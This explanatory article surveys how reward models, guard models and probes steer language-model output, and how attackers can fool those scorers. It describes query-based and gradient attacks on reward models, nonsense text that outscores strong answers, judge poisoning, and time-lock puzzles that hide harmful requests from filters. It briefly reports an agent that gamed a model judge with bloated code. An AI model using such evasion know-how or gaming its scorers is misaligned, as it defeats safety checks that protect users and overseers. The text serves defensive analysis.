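# Attacks on the scorer in guided decoding: reward models, guard models and ensemble defenses

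## What is a scorer, and how does it steer a language model's output?

Guided decoding controls the text a language model writes without retraining the model. A second model, called the scorer, grades the text from the first, called the generator, either as it is being written or once it is complete. A fixed rule then uses the grade to decide which text to keep, make more likely or withhold from the user. Developers use guided decoding to pick a correct solution from many attempts at a mathematics problem, for instance, or to keep harmful material from users. It is attractive because replacing a scorer costs much less than retraining a large generator.

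When a scorer decides which text gets through, its mistakes affect the output, however carefully the developer trained the generator. Scorers are also learned models, and an attacker can deliberately trigger some of their mistakes.

### One token at a time

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the prefix (the part of the response written so far), the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The decoding program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. The program repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response. A scorer can intervene between any two draws or after the last one.

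### What a scorer reads and what it returns

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating the response's quality. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this usually takes one pass over the full text, so grading a response takes much less compute than writing it.

Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training widens the gap between their scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard training loss as −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)), where R is the score and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted chance of about 73% that a person prefers the higher-scored answer. The loss depends only on the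 gap, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, which makes it hard to set a fixed cut-off.

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, given the problem and the earlier steps. Liu and colleagues point out that, depending on the training labels, the score can measure either whether the step is correct or how likely a solution that continues from it is to reach the right answer. A true but useless step scores well on correctness but may score badly on the likelihood of reaching the right answer.

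Both of these usually have an extra output layer that produces the number. A model judge lacks this layer. It is an ordinary language model instructed to grade, and it gives its verdict as text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls such scorers generative and notes that they can return either a written critique or the probabilities of particular tokens, so a designer who needs a number can use the probability of the word "yes". The formats in *ScalePRM* (2025) range from only a yes or no on the final answer, to a verdict on every step, to a written rationale before each verdict.

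A guard model is a safety classifier. The guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the developers of the Qwen language models, takes a written policy and the conversation as input and returns a label of safe, controversial or unsafe. It also gives the category of harm and, for responses, whether the response is a refusal.

The last kind of scorer, a probe, is a small classifier that takes the generator's activations as input instead of text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the generator computes while processing each token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the simplest version of a probe as σ(Wᵀψ + b). The probe multiplies the activations ψ by learned weights W and adds a constant b, and the function σ converts the sum into a probability of harm. Because the generator computes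 the activations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. However, it works only with the generator whose activations it was trained on.

### Picking the best of several responses

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-N, which applies it only after generation has finished. The program samples N complete responses to the same prompt, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. Only the ranking matters, so a reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the choice.

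In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) tried this on eight generators with N = 30. On a dataset of prompts about helpfulness and harm, GPT-4.1, acting as evaluator, preferred the selected response to an unguided one in 62% to 77% of cases, depending on the generator. The scorer had 0.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the generators' roughly 7 to 8 billion. The paper also tests a method that builds responses in blocks of fixed length, sampling several candidates for each block and continuing from the highest-scoring one. With the same total computation and most of the samples used on the early blocks, the preference rate rose to 73% to 80%. This method requires the scorer to grade unfinished text, which is harder for a model trained on complete answers.

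Designers often want responses that are both helpful and harmless. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and rank responses by the helpfulness score minus λ times the harm score. They set λ on a small set of calibration prompts so that expected harm stays within a set limit. Because the ranking combines both scores into one number, a large enough error in the helpfulness score can outweigh a correct harm score.

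Best-of-N suffers from a scorer's mistake only if the overrated response turns up among the N samples, which becomes likelier as N grows.

### Steering each token

Token-level steering applies the score at every draw. Chittepu and colleagues give the common rule as:

weight of a token = base probability × exp(w × reward)

The base probability is the one the generator assigns to the candidate token. The reward is the scorer's score for the prefix with that token appended, and w sets the strength of the steering. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights turns them back into probabilities. At w = 0 the generator's distribution is unchanged, and as w rises, probability shifts toward the tokens with the highest scores.

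Suppose the generator is choosing between three tokens and w = 1. The scorer rates the first as neutral and the second as good. The third leads to bad output, so the scorer should rate it −2. The table shows what happens when it does and when it returns +3 instead.

| Token | Base probability | Correct reward | Weight | Steered probability | Reward with error | Weight | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
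| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 42.0% | 0 | 0.600 | 17.5% |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 57.1% | 1 | 0.815 | 23.8% |
| Third | 0.1 | −2 | 0.014 | 0.9% | +3 | 2.009 | 58.7% |

When the rewards are correct, steering cuts the bad token's probability from 10% to about 1%. One wrong reward raises it to about 59% instead, nearly six times its probability in the unguided generator, so the system would have been safer at this position without a scorer. The other two tokens lose more than half their probability even though their rewards are correct, because the probabilities of all the tokens must sum to 100%.

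Because the reward is exponentiated, an error of 5 multiplies a token's weight by e⁵, or about 148. The misjudged token would have reached 29% at w = 0.5 and 93% at w = 2. Raising w therefore increases the effect of the scorer's errors along with that of its accurate judgments.

Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, because it cancels in the division. Token-level steering, like best-of-N, can therefore use a reward model whose zero point has no meaning. But it only approximates the best policy for whole responses. Chittepu and colleagues note that an exact token-level version of that policy would have to account for every possible continuation, which is not computable in practice.

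### Filtering tokens by a threshold

A designer can also use the score only to rule tokens out. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) bases its filter on the value of a prefix, which is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the generator simply continues from there. The filter admits a token only if the value of the prefix with that token appended is at least a threshold c.

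1. Start from the prompt and an empty response.
2. Draw a candidate token from the generator's own distribution and estimate the value of the prefix with that token added.
3. If the estimate is c or higher, keep the token and move to the next position.
4. If it is lower, draw more candidates, up to K in total, and keep the first one that reaches c.
5. If all K candidates fail, fall back on the one with the highest estimated value.
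6. Repeat from step 2 until the end token appears.

The experiments used K = 40. Except when the fallback applies, the result is the generator's distribution with the failing tokens removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion.

The three tokens from the table show how filtering differs from steering. With a cut-off at a reward of −1, the filter removes the third token and leaves the others at 67% and 33%. If the scorer misjudges the third token as +3, the token passes, but only at its original 10%. A high score doesn't raise a token's probability, so the worst that a single false acceptance can do at this step is undo the filter. The fallback is an exception because it keeps the token with the highest score, which can be an overrated token that still misses the cut-off. At K = 40, the fallback rate stayed below 10% in every setting except the most aggressive filter on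 one dataset, where it was 68%.

Einbinder and colleagues generalize this comparison. Under exponential steering with strength λ (the same role as w above), errors of at most η in the estimated values can shift up to tanh(λη/2) of the probability from some tokens to others. For an error of 0.1, that is about 10% at λ = 2 and 46% at λ = 10. Under the filter, an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold c, so the effect depends on how much probability is on tokens with values close to c. When that probability is large, the filter can be more fragile than exponential steering.

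They also tested this by adding random noise to the value estimates. The filter produced a larger share of harmless responses than exponential steering in 14 of 15 comparisons. On one dataset, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% for the unguided generator to 93.5% without noise and 94.5% with the strongest noise. Random noise is a mild test, though, because it raises and lowers scores indiscriminately, while an attacker looks for an input where the error is large and in the attacker's favor.

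The scorer in these experiments was a probe, a three-layer network that takes the generator's activations as input. The researchers trained it on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 sampled responses per prompt, which a model judge labeled safe or unsafe. They checked 280 of the judge's labels by hand and agreed with 256. The same judge model graded the final results, so any consistent labeling errors it makes would affect both the training data and the final scores.

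If the value estimates were exact, a theorem in the paper would limit how often the filter disturbs a response that was going to be safe anyway. The limit is c/(1 − c) multiplied by the average odds of an unsafe response. For a generator that is safe 86% of the time on every prompt, this is about 16% at c = 0.5 and 4% at c = 0.2. Learned estimates are not exact, so Einbinder and colleagues choose c by calibration. They take the safe responses from 1,000 held-out examples, record the lowest value each one reaches, and set c so that no more than a chosen share of them falls below c.

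This second guarantee holds for any scorer, even a bad one, but it covers only unnecessary interventions. A bad scorer forces c down, which lets more unsafe text through. The guarantee also assumes that new responses come from the same source as the calibration set, and this need not hold under attack.

### Stopping a response partway

A streaming guard labels the response as the model generates it, and the program cuts the response off if the guard labels it unsafe. The guard does not change the token probabilities.

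The main design choice is how often to check. According to *SentGuard* (2026), checking after every token reacts fastest but requires one guard call per token and often judges fragments, while checking at the end gives the guard the full context but is too late to interrupt the output. *SentGuard* compromises by checking at sentence boundaries. The generator writes the next sentence while the guard examines the text so far, and the user sees only sentences that have already passed.

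The streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels every token and flags a response only after two bad labels in a row, so that one mistaken label does not cut off a harmless answer. Its developers tested it on 813 unsafe responses in which human annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. In about 86% of them, the first flag fell inside that sentence.

Timing therefore needs its own measure. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026) counts a flag as on time if it comes before the end of the sentence marked unsafe. The paper's guard estimates how harmful the likely continuations are, while Qwen3Guard detects text that is already unsafe. On the same 813 responses, the paper's guard was on time in 92.6% of cases, late in 2.5% and raised no flag in 4.9%. Qwen3Guard's largest streaming model, on its stricter setting, was on time in 89.9%, late in 2.2% and raised no flag in 7.9%. A plain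 detection rate would count the late flags as successes, although by then a user watching the text appear has read the unsafe sentence.

### Errors, thresholds and attack success

A scorer makes a false pass when it accepts or overrates text it should reject, and a false block when it rejects text it should accept. The third token's score of +3 is a false pass, even though nothing in that system formally accepts or rejects text.

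The literature has several easily confused names for these errors. Work on guard models usually treats "unsafe" as the positive result, so a false block is a false positive and a false pass is a false negative. Einbinder and colleagues use the hypothesis-testing term "type-I error" for an unnecessary intervention, which is also a false block.

When unsafe text is rare, a scorer can have high overall accuracy and still pass much of the unsafe text. On one dataset, Einbinder and colleagues classified responses by their probe's average score over the last quarter of the text. This method classified 93.5% of all responses correctly but caught only 59% of the unsafe ones.

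A threshold is the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. Moving it reduces either false flags or missed unsafe items but increases the other, and no setting suits every purpose. For example, Qwen3Guard has a middle label between safe and unsafe, which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe. F1 measures the guard's performance by combining the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe items that it catches, on a scale up to 100. Switching the largest model from strict to loose mode raises F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on one public set of prompts but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on another. The model is the same in both modes, but "unsafe" is defined differently in the two datasets.

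Developers of deployed systems tend to set the limit on false blocks first, because ordinary users vastly outnumber attackers. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their main classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production. Once the limit is set, the rate of false passes depends on how well the scorer separates harmful text from harmless text. A system can also have two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a design for Google's Gemini models in which a probe settles the clear cases and a language model, which takes more compute, handles those that score between the two thresholds.

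False-pass rates are measured on a fixed collection of text. For text designed to fool the system, the usual measure is the attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks judged successful. They argue that many published comparisons of these rates are unsound, partly because studies count successes differently. For example, an attack that works on 10% of tries has a success rate of 10% if each try counts separately, but 88% if it gets 20 independent tries and needs only one success.

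Their other concern is the word "judged", because whether each attack worked is often decided by a model, which makes errors of its own. These errors matter particularly for attacks on scorers. If the judge shares the scorer's weakness, it also misses the harmful text that the scorer missed, and the study records a successful attack as a failure.

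## What does an attacker gain by fooling the scorer instead of the generator?

An attacker who wants a guided system to produce bad text can try to change what the generator writes or how the scorer rates it. The scorer is plausibly the easier target. The gain from fooling it depends mostly on how the system uses the score.

### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

The prompt is the most direct channel, because a guard model that screens prompts reads exactly what the attacker typed. The attack can also arrive in a document or file that the system takes in from elsewhere, so an innocent user can set it off. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) imagine attackers posting doctored images online for others to upload. The response is the hardest channel to control. A reward model grades what the generator wrote, and the attacker can affect that text only through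 a prompt or document that makes the generator write in a certain way.

A model judge's grading instructions are also vulnerable. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that compared attackers who write the graded text with attackers who tamper with the judge's instructions. Tampering had a success rate 15 percentage points higher on average, but someone who can edit the instructions already has access to the system. Attackers can also interfere during training. In another study in the review, poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's score.

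The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the channel. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and black-box if the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the results. Gray-box attacks lie in between. A black-box attacker who sees a score can tell whether each small change to the input helped, while one who sees only a label learns something only when the label flips. Even so, NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker who cannot query the scorer can still craft an input against a similar model and hope that it also fools the scorer.

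Attackers also differ in how much they know about the defense. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defense that rewrites prompts before they reach the generator, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defense, those who know that some defense is present, and those who know the exact rule and can optimize against it. Its experiments replay fixed attacks, so they test the defense only against unaware attackers, and the paper disclaims any robustness against attackers who know the rule. According to NIST, researchers have a history of publishing defenses that they tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks later broke.

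The attacker's goal determines which scorer error they need. An attacker who wants harmful text needs the scorer to pass it, which NIST would class as an integrity violation. An attacker who wants to make a service unusable, such as a competitor, needs the scorer to block harmless text, which reduces the service's availability. If the scorer compares responses, the attacker only needs to change their ranking.

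### Is the scorer really the weaker target?

Scorers are often much smaller than generators. *Overflip* (2026) studies guard models of 22 million to 596 million parameters under attack from people who see only labels or confidence scores. Generators commonly have billions. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that a filter has to use less compute than the generator. If the filter were equally powerful, the developer could use it instead, and would also have to ask who checks the filter.

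Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker can exploit the gap in computing power between a filter and the generator it protects. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message cryptographically so that creating the puzzle is quick but opening it takes a set amount of computation. The attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like an ordinary prompt. A generator that runs for long enough opens the puzzle and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster cannot open it or even distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, and it shows only that some generators cannot be protected by such a filter. Ball and colleagues concede that the generator in the proof, which solves puzzles hidden in its prompts, may be contrived.

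Size is also a poor guide to what a scorer can detect. Some reward models are as large as the generator. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026), for example, uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model to train a generator with the same base model. A probe is tiny, but it uses the generator's own computation. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on 500 query-prefix pairs, with eight continuations sampled for each. The probe's score on prefixes that were still safe rose steadily with the share of continuations that turned unsafe. The impossibility proof covers filters that work from outside the generator, so it does not rule out this kind of scorer.

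The second supposed weakness is that many scorers have public weights. An attacker can download one and test inputs against it without limit and without anyone noticing. But weights may add little if the attacker can already see scores. Tamber and colleagues edited responses that a reward model had correctly ranked below a better one, until the model ranked them first. Token swaps guided by the model's gradients, which require the weights, succeeded on 95% of responses. Without the weights, random edits to characters and words succeeded on 93%, and word swaps proposed by a separate language model succeeded on 99%. Both of these methods need many scores, though. With 256 candidates per round and an average of 49 rounds, the word swaps needed roughly 12,000 scores per response. A service that limits queries or returns only labels would make this much harder.

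Comparisons between open and closed models don't settle the question either. In one study that Al Masoud and colleagues review, attacks on open judges succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on average, against 27% to 44% for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. These models also differ in size and training, so the gap could have causes other than public weights. Generators can have public weights too. An attacker who can download the generator can run it without a scorer, and then has a reason to attack the scorer only if the target is somebody else's system.

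A scorer also stays fixed while attackers probe it, so an error that one person finds keeps working for everyone else. But the generator's weights are also fixed in guided decoding, and the scorer is easier to replace. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes optimization against a fixed scorer from a cycle in which developers repair the scorer and the optimizer responds. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which led a model judge to accept wrong answers. The researchers added a style check, and the exploit stopped working. Someone has to notice such a problem before it can be fixed, which is harder in a deployed system than in a training run where researchers are watching the outputs.

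The strongest reason to attack the scorer is that a scorer reduces a whole text to one number. Tamber and colleagues point out that this makes success easy to define, because the attack works if the worse text outscores the better one. With open-ended generation, the attacker has to decide what counts as a harmful answer and check for it. A single number is also convenient to optimize. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes training a language model to produce text that a leading reward model scores highly. Under the two versions of the method, 97.6% and 100% of the outputs outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, although none of the text was meaningful language. The attacker does not need to see the number. In *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inferred a model's reward signal from outside and used it to attack the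 model.

### The generator still has to write the text

The gibberish result also shows why fooling a scorer may gain an attacker very little. Someone who wants harmful instructions has no use for high-scoring nonsense. A fooled filter can only let through what the generator writes, so the attacker still gets nothing harmful if the generator refuses to write it.

An attack on a filter may therefore need a single input that both gets past the filter and draws a harmful answer from the generator. Suppose an altered prompt gets past a guard model 80% of the time and draws a harmful answer from the generator 5% of the time. If the two events are independent, the attack works 4% of the time, and a study that reports only the 80% greatly overstates the danger. In practice the two events may well be related. An alteration that obscures the meaning of a request for the guard may also obscure it for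 the generator, which would make the combined rate lower than 4%. The time-lock construction is the opposite case, because the generator can decipher the prompts that the filter cannot.

The problem is worse for an attacker who must fool a scorer of responses. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, the attacker edits the response directly. In guided decoding, the generator would have to produce those edits itself, and it is unlikely to write misspelled words or odd substitutions unless something in its context leads it to. High success rates on edited text are therefore good evidence that a scorer makes errors, but weak evidence that an attacker who controls only the prompt can trigger them.

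For some goals, the generator hardly matters. An attacker who wants to deny legitimate users an answer needs only to fool the filter into blocking them. Similarly, an attacker who writes one of the candidates that a judge compares, such as a web page competing to be a search result, needs only to fool the judge. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack of this type that succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases.

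### When the scorer promotes the text it overrates

The objection also weakens when the scorer does more than filter. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction in which bidders must guess what an item is worth. The winner is usually someone who guessed too high, which economists call the winner's curse. Likewise, the highest-scoring of many responses is disproportionately likely to be one the scorer overrates.

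A hypothetical example shows how much the effect of a scoring error depends on the architecture. Suppose that for some prompt, 1% of the generator's responses begin with a token that always leads to harmful text, and the rest are harmless. The scorer gives all harmless responses the same score and should score harmful ones 5 points lower, below the filter's threshold. The table gives the chance that the user receives a harmful response if the scorer is right, if it scores harmful responses the same as harmless ones, and if it scores them 5 points higher. Best-of-N breaks ties at random. Token-level steering uses a strength of w = 1, and its scorer gives the first token the same score as the full response.

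| System | Correct score | Same score as harmless text | 5 points above harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Filter | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Best-of-N, N = 30 | almost 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Token-level steering | 0.007% | 1% | 60% |

If the scorer only fails to detect the harm, all three systems perform the same as having no scorer. They differ only when it scores the harmful text higher than harmless text. With the filter, the user's risk stays at 1%. Best-of-N returns the harmful response whenever it appears among the 30 samples, whether its lead is 0.1 points or 5. With steering, the risk depends on the size of the lead, and a lead of 0.1 would raise it to only 1.1%. Real harmless responses vary in score, so under best-of-N an overrated response has to beat the best of the other 29, and small errors matter less than they do in this example.

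Scores that are too low are usually less useful to someone seeking harmful text, because if a scorer underrates one good response, best-of-N will normally return another. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in training, where a model learned to exploit scorers that were too generous, while scorers that were too strict only diluted the training signal. The paper recommends erring on the strict side if a developer has to choose, but its experiments trained no model above 4 billion parameters. A strict scorer also helps an attacker who wants false blocks.

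The generator still limits what best-of-N can do. Wahi notes that best-of-N returns only text that the generator sampled, so it can multiply the probability of any one response by at most N. If the generator writes the harmful response once in a million times, best-of-30 returns it about 0.003% of the time, even if the scorer ranks it above everything else. The attacker then has to find a prompt or document that makes the response more likely. Raising its probability to 1% would be enough for best-of-30 to return it 26% of the time, as in the table, whereas with a filter the attacker would have to make the generator itself produce it 26% of the time.

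Token-level steering can go further, because it applies the scorer's error again at each draw. Suppose the harmful text requires three unlikely tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1% given the ones before. The unguided generator writes all three about once in a million attempts. If the scorer overrates each of the three prefixes by 5 points relative to the alternatives, steering raises the probability of each token to 60% and of the whole sequence to about 22%.

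*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) steers a generator with a reward model to collect the reward model's mistakes for retraining. To find bad responses that score highly, the method steers toward high reward but starts from an already misaligned generator, which readily proposes bad continuations.

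## Why are unfinished responses hard to score?

Token-level steering and streaming guards both depend on scores for unfinished responses, but many reward models and guard models are trained only on complete ones. A scorer can rank complete responses well and still score unfinished ones inaccurately.

### What training on complete responses leaves open

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained on complete responses can assign any value to a prefix. The standard loss depends only on the scores of two complete responses, so two reward models that give every complete response the same score have the same loss, even if they score every prefix differently.

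Their extreme example is a reward model that returns 0 for every prefix and the correct score for every complete response. Its loss is as low as possible, but in token-level steering all candidate tokens tie at every position before the last, so the generator writes almost the whole response as if it had no scorer. Real reward models do not behave this badly, because they extrapolate from complete responses to shorter text. The theorem shows only that this extrapolation is never tested on the training data.

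Rashid and colleagues also trained a reward model on prefixes and used it to steer a generator that summarized Reddit posts. A separate reward model graded the summaries. The average grade rose from 1.57 with the ordinary reward model to 2.06 with the new one, with a standard error of about 0.2. On a dialogue dataset, the improvement was smaller than the standard error. Best-of-10 avoids the problem because it scores only complete responses, and its average grade on the dialogue data was 0.17, much better than the best steered result of −0.88.

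Guard models have the same weakness. *SentGuard* reports a test in which guards received safe and unsafe responses one sentence at a time. On a dataset of reasoning text followed by an answer, the version of Qwen3Guard built for complete responses reached an F1 of 95.3 on the whole text. When run on every prefix, it flagged 45% of the safe responses at some point, compared with 12.6% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version.

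Adding prefixes to the training data helps. On a public benchmark, a guard trained only on complete responses caught 61% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences, and the same guard trained on prefixes as well caught 89%. A guard can catch more unsafe responses just by flagging more text, but the one trained on prefixes flagged only 4.5% of the safe responses.

### The score a prefix should have

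Kavumba and colleagues define the risk of a prefix as the expected harm of the responses that could grow out of it:

risk(prompt, prefix) = average of harm(prompt, prefix + continuation) over all continuations

The risk of an unfinished response is the average harm of its possible completions, weighted by their probability, where a judge rates the harm of each completion from 0 to 1. If the judge answers only yes or no, the risk is 1 minus the value that value-filtered decoding compares with its threshold. For a reward model, the corresponding quantity is the average reward, weighted the same way.

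*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives the example of a response that opens with "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. If the generator writes the procedure 10% of the time, this harmless opening has a risk of 0.10. If the next few words announce a list of quantities, and 85% of the continuations from there contain a usable procedure, the risk rises to 0.85 even though the text still contains nothing harmful.

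A scorer that detects only harm already present would let this second prefix through. One that predicts later harm would stop it before the user received anything dangerous, but would also stop the 15% of responses that would have stayed harmless. Even a perfect predictor faces this trade-off, because the harmful and harmless responses are still identical at that point.

The risk of an opening also depends on which model writes the rest. The same opening is safer if the generator nearly always refuses. An attacker can raise the risk without changing the opening, by using a prompt that makes the procedure more likely to follow. A scorer can account for this only if it reads the prompt and has learned how the generator responds to such prompts.

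### Where the training labels come from

No dataset contains the true risk of a prefix, so developers must approximate it. The table shows the labels three methods would give one response, which starts with the opening above and ends with the procedure.

| Text so far | Copy the full response's label | Sample continuations | Find the first unsafe token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
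| The opening and the announcement of a list | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| The same text and the harmful instructions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

**Copying the label** of a full response to each of its prefixes takes the least work. Rashid and colleagues did this for preferences, treating each prefix of the better response as better than the prefix of the same length from the worse one. According to Lenin and colleagues, Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers also learned from copied labels. Kavumba and colleagues object that this method marks words like "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe response.

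The objection is weaker than it sounds because the same words also begin safe responses, where they are labeled 0. A model trained on both learns roughly what share of responses with that opening are unsafe. Rashid and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences. With unlimited data, the gap between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response starting with the first prefix is preferred to one starting with the second.

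The main problem is that this average covers the continuations in the training data instead of those the generator would write. Training sets for guards contain far more unsafe text than ordinary traffic does. In HaloGuard's first training set, for example, 30% of the responses were unsafe. Long prefixes also rarely occur more than once, so they have few continuations to average.

**Sampling continuations** estimates the risk directly. To train StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models each write four continuations of a prefix. Qwen3Guard scored the 16 completed responses, and the average score became the prefix's label. This takes a lot of computation, and any consistent error in Qwen3Guard's scores carries over into the labels.

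The results also depend on which model writes the continuations. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote all of them, the resulting guard was on time for 93.8% of the 813 unsafe responses in Qwen3Guard's timing test and flagged 5.2% of a set of harmless responses. With a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. Using the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average raised the on-time rate from 92.6% to 95.1%, but it also raised the share of harmless responses flagged from 4.5% to 6.8%.

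**Finding the first unsafe token** gives every earlier token a safe label and every later one an unsafe label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a two-part test for locating it:

1. Several language models continue the response from each prefix, and the full-response guard labels the results. The prefix fails this check if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
2. A larger model judges the prefix by itself, with instructions not to predict what comes next.
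3. The first token whose prefix fails the safety check in both parts becomes the boundary.

The second part is needed because language models sometimes continue harmless text in harmful ways, so the first part alone would place the boundary too early. In the example, the announcement of a list reaches 85% in the first part, but the larger model should find nothing unsafe in it. The method aims to detect harm that is already present, so it discards the information it generated that a forecast would need.

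For part of their data, Lenin and colleagues generate a safe passage and a harmful continuation separately and join them, so they know exactly where the harm begins. *SentGuard* uses whole sentences instead. In its training set of 62,000 full and partial conversations, the text so far is labeled safe, uncertain or unsafe. The set includes extra prefixes from around the first unsafe sentence.

### Guards that flag the prompt instead of the response

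A guard trained with a label for every token may still learn to ignore the response. In HaloGuard's first training set, 97.8% of unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so a guard can do well on such data by using only the prompt.

Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The first version of their guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged the safe response alone. On the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. These results suggest that the guard was reacting to the prompt, which both responses shared.

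They then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new responses, in which every safe response was paired with a harmful response to the same prompt. In an early attempt, different models had written the safe and harmful responses in each pair. Accuracy on the matched pairs rose to 88%, but F1 on public benchmarks barely changed, and Lenin and colleagues suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognize the models' writing styles.

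The released guard averages the weights of the original and the retrained copy. Its F1 on six benchmarks is 83.6, up from 72.8, with 38% fewer false blocks. But averaging also undoes some of the correction, and choosing a guard by its benchmark score can hide this loss. In an earlier round, the retrained copy detected 72.6% of the harm that began mid-response and had an F1 of 76.3, while the average of the two had a higher F1 of 81.0 but detected only 47.6% of that harm.

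In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how early other guards flag unsafe responses. They took 300 responses in which the unsafe passage was easy to locate, and human annotators marked the tokens that contained explicitly risky content. The researchers then compared the position of each guard's first flag, as a fraction of the response's length, with that of the first marked token. Two guards trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard's largest streaming model and SCM, placed many more of their first flags near the start than the annotators did. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on individual keywords.

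Their own guard needs no token labels. It takes a guard built for complete responses and breaks its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each activation with only a few active features. The method selects the features, typically 32, that best separate safe from unsafe examples and takes their weighted sum at each token. The resulting flags were close to the human marks. The guard's average F1 on three sets of responses was 84.3, against 77.0 for the best streaming competitor, but nearly all of the lead came from one dataset, and on another it scored 3.4 points lower.

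Forecasting guards are designed to flag unsafe responses early, so an early flag on an unsafe response is not necessarily a mistake. It becomes a mistake if the same cue also triggers flags on safe responses. The 300-response test measures only how early the flags come, so the matched pairs are better evidence of a fault.

Qwen3Guard's timing test has the opposite weakness, because all 813 of its responses are unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues note that in 91% of them, the first sentence is already unsafe. A guard that flagged the opening words of every response would therefore always be on time and would pick the right sentence 91% of the time. This makes Qwen3Guard's 86% weak evidence that it responds to the content. To address this, Kavumba and colleagues also report how often guards flag harmless responses, and the rates for StreamGuard (4.5%) and Qwen3Guard (4.6%) are about equal.

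Guards wrongly block more harmless requests on sensitive topics when they lack the context of the complete response. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on four collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The system wrongly refused 28.4% of them with Qwen3Guard's smallest streaming model, compared with 17.1% with a model of the same size that read the prompt and the complete response.

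The proposed remedy adds a second check when the streaming guard flags a token. A version of the same model with extra trained weights summarizes the likely continuation, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the response only if both verdicts are unsafe. Wrong refusals fell to 7.2%. Qwen3Guard's largest streaming model achieved much of the same reduction without a second check, with a rate of 11.4%. The second check can run to 1,024 tokens while the generator keeps writing, so the user may read the flagged text before the verdict arrives unless the program holds it back.

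### How four streaming guards compare

| Guard | Parameters | Checks after | What a prefix's label describes | Average F1 on six shared benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8 billion | Every token | Harm already in the text | 80.4 |
| StreamGuard | 8 billion | Every token | Expected harm of continuations | 81.9 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | Every token | Harm already in the text | 83.6 |
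| *SentGuard* | 4 billion | Every sentence | Harm evident by the end of the sentence | Not tested on the full set |

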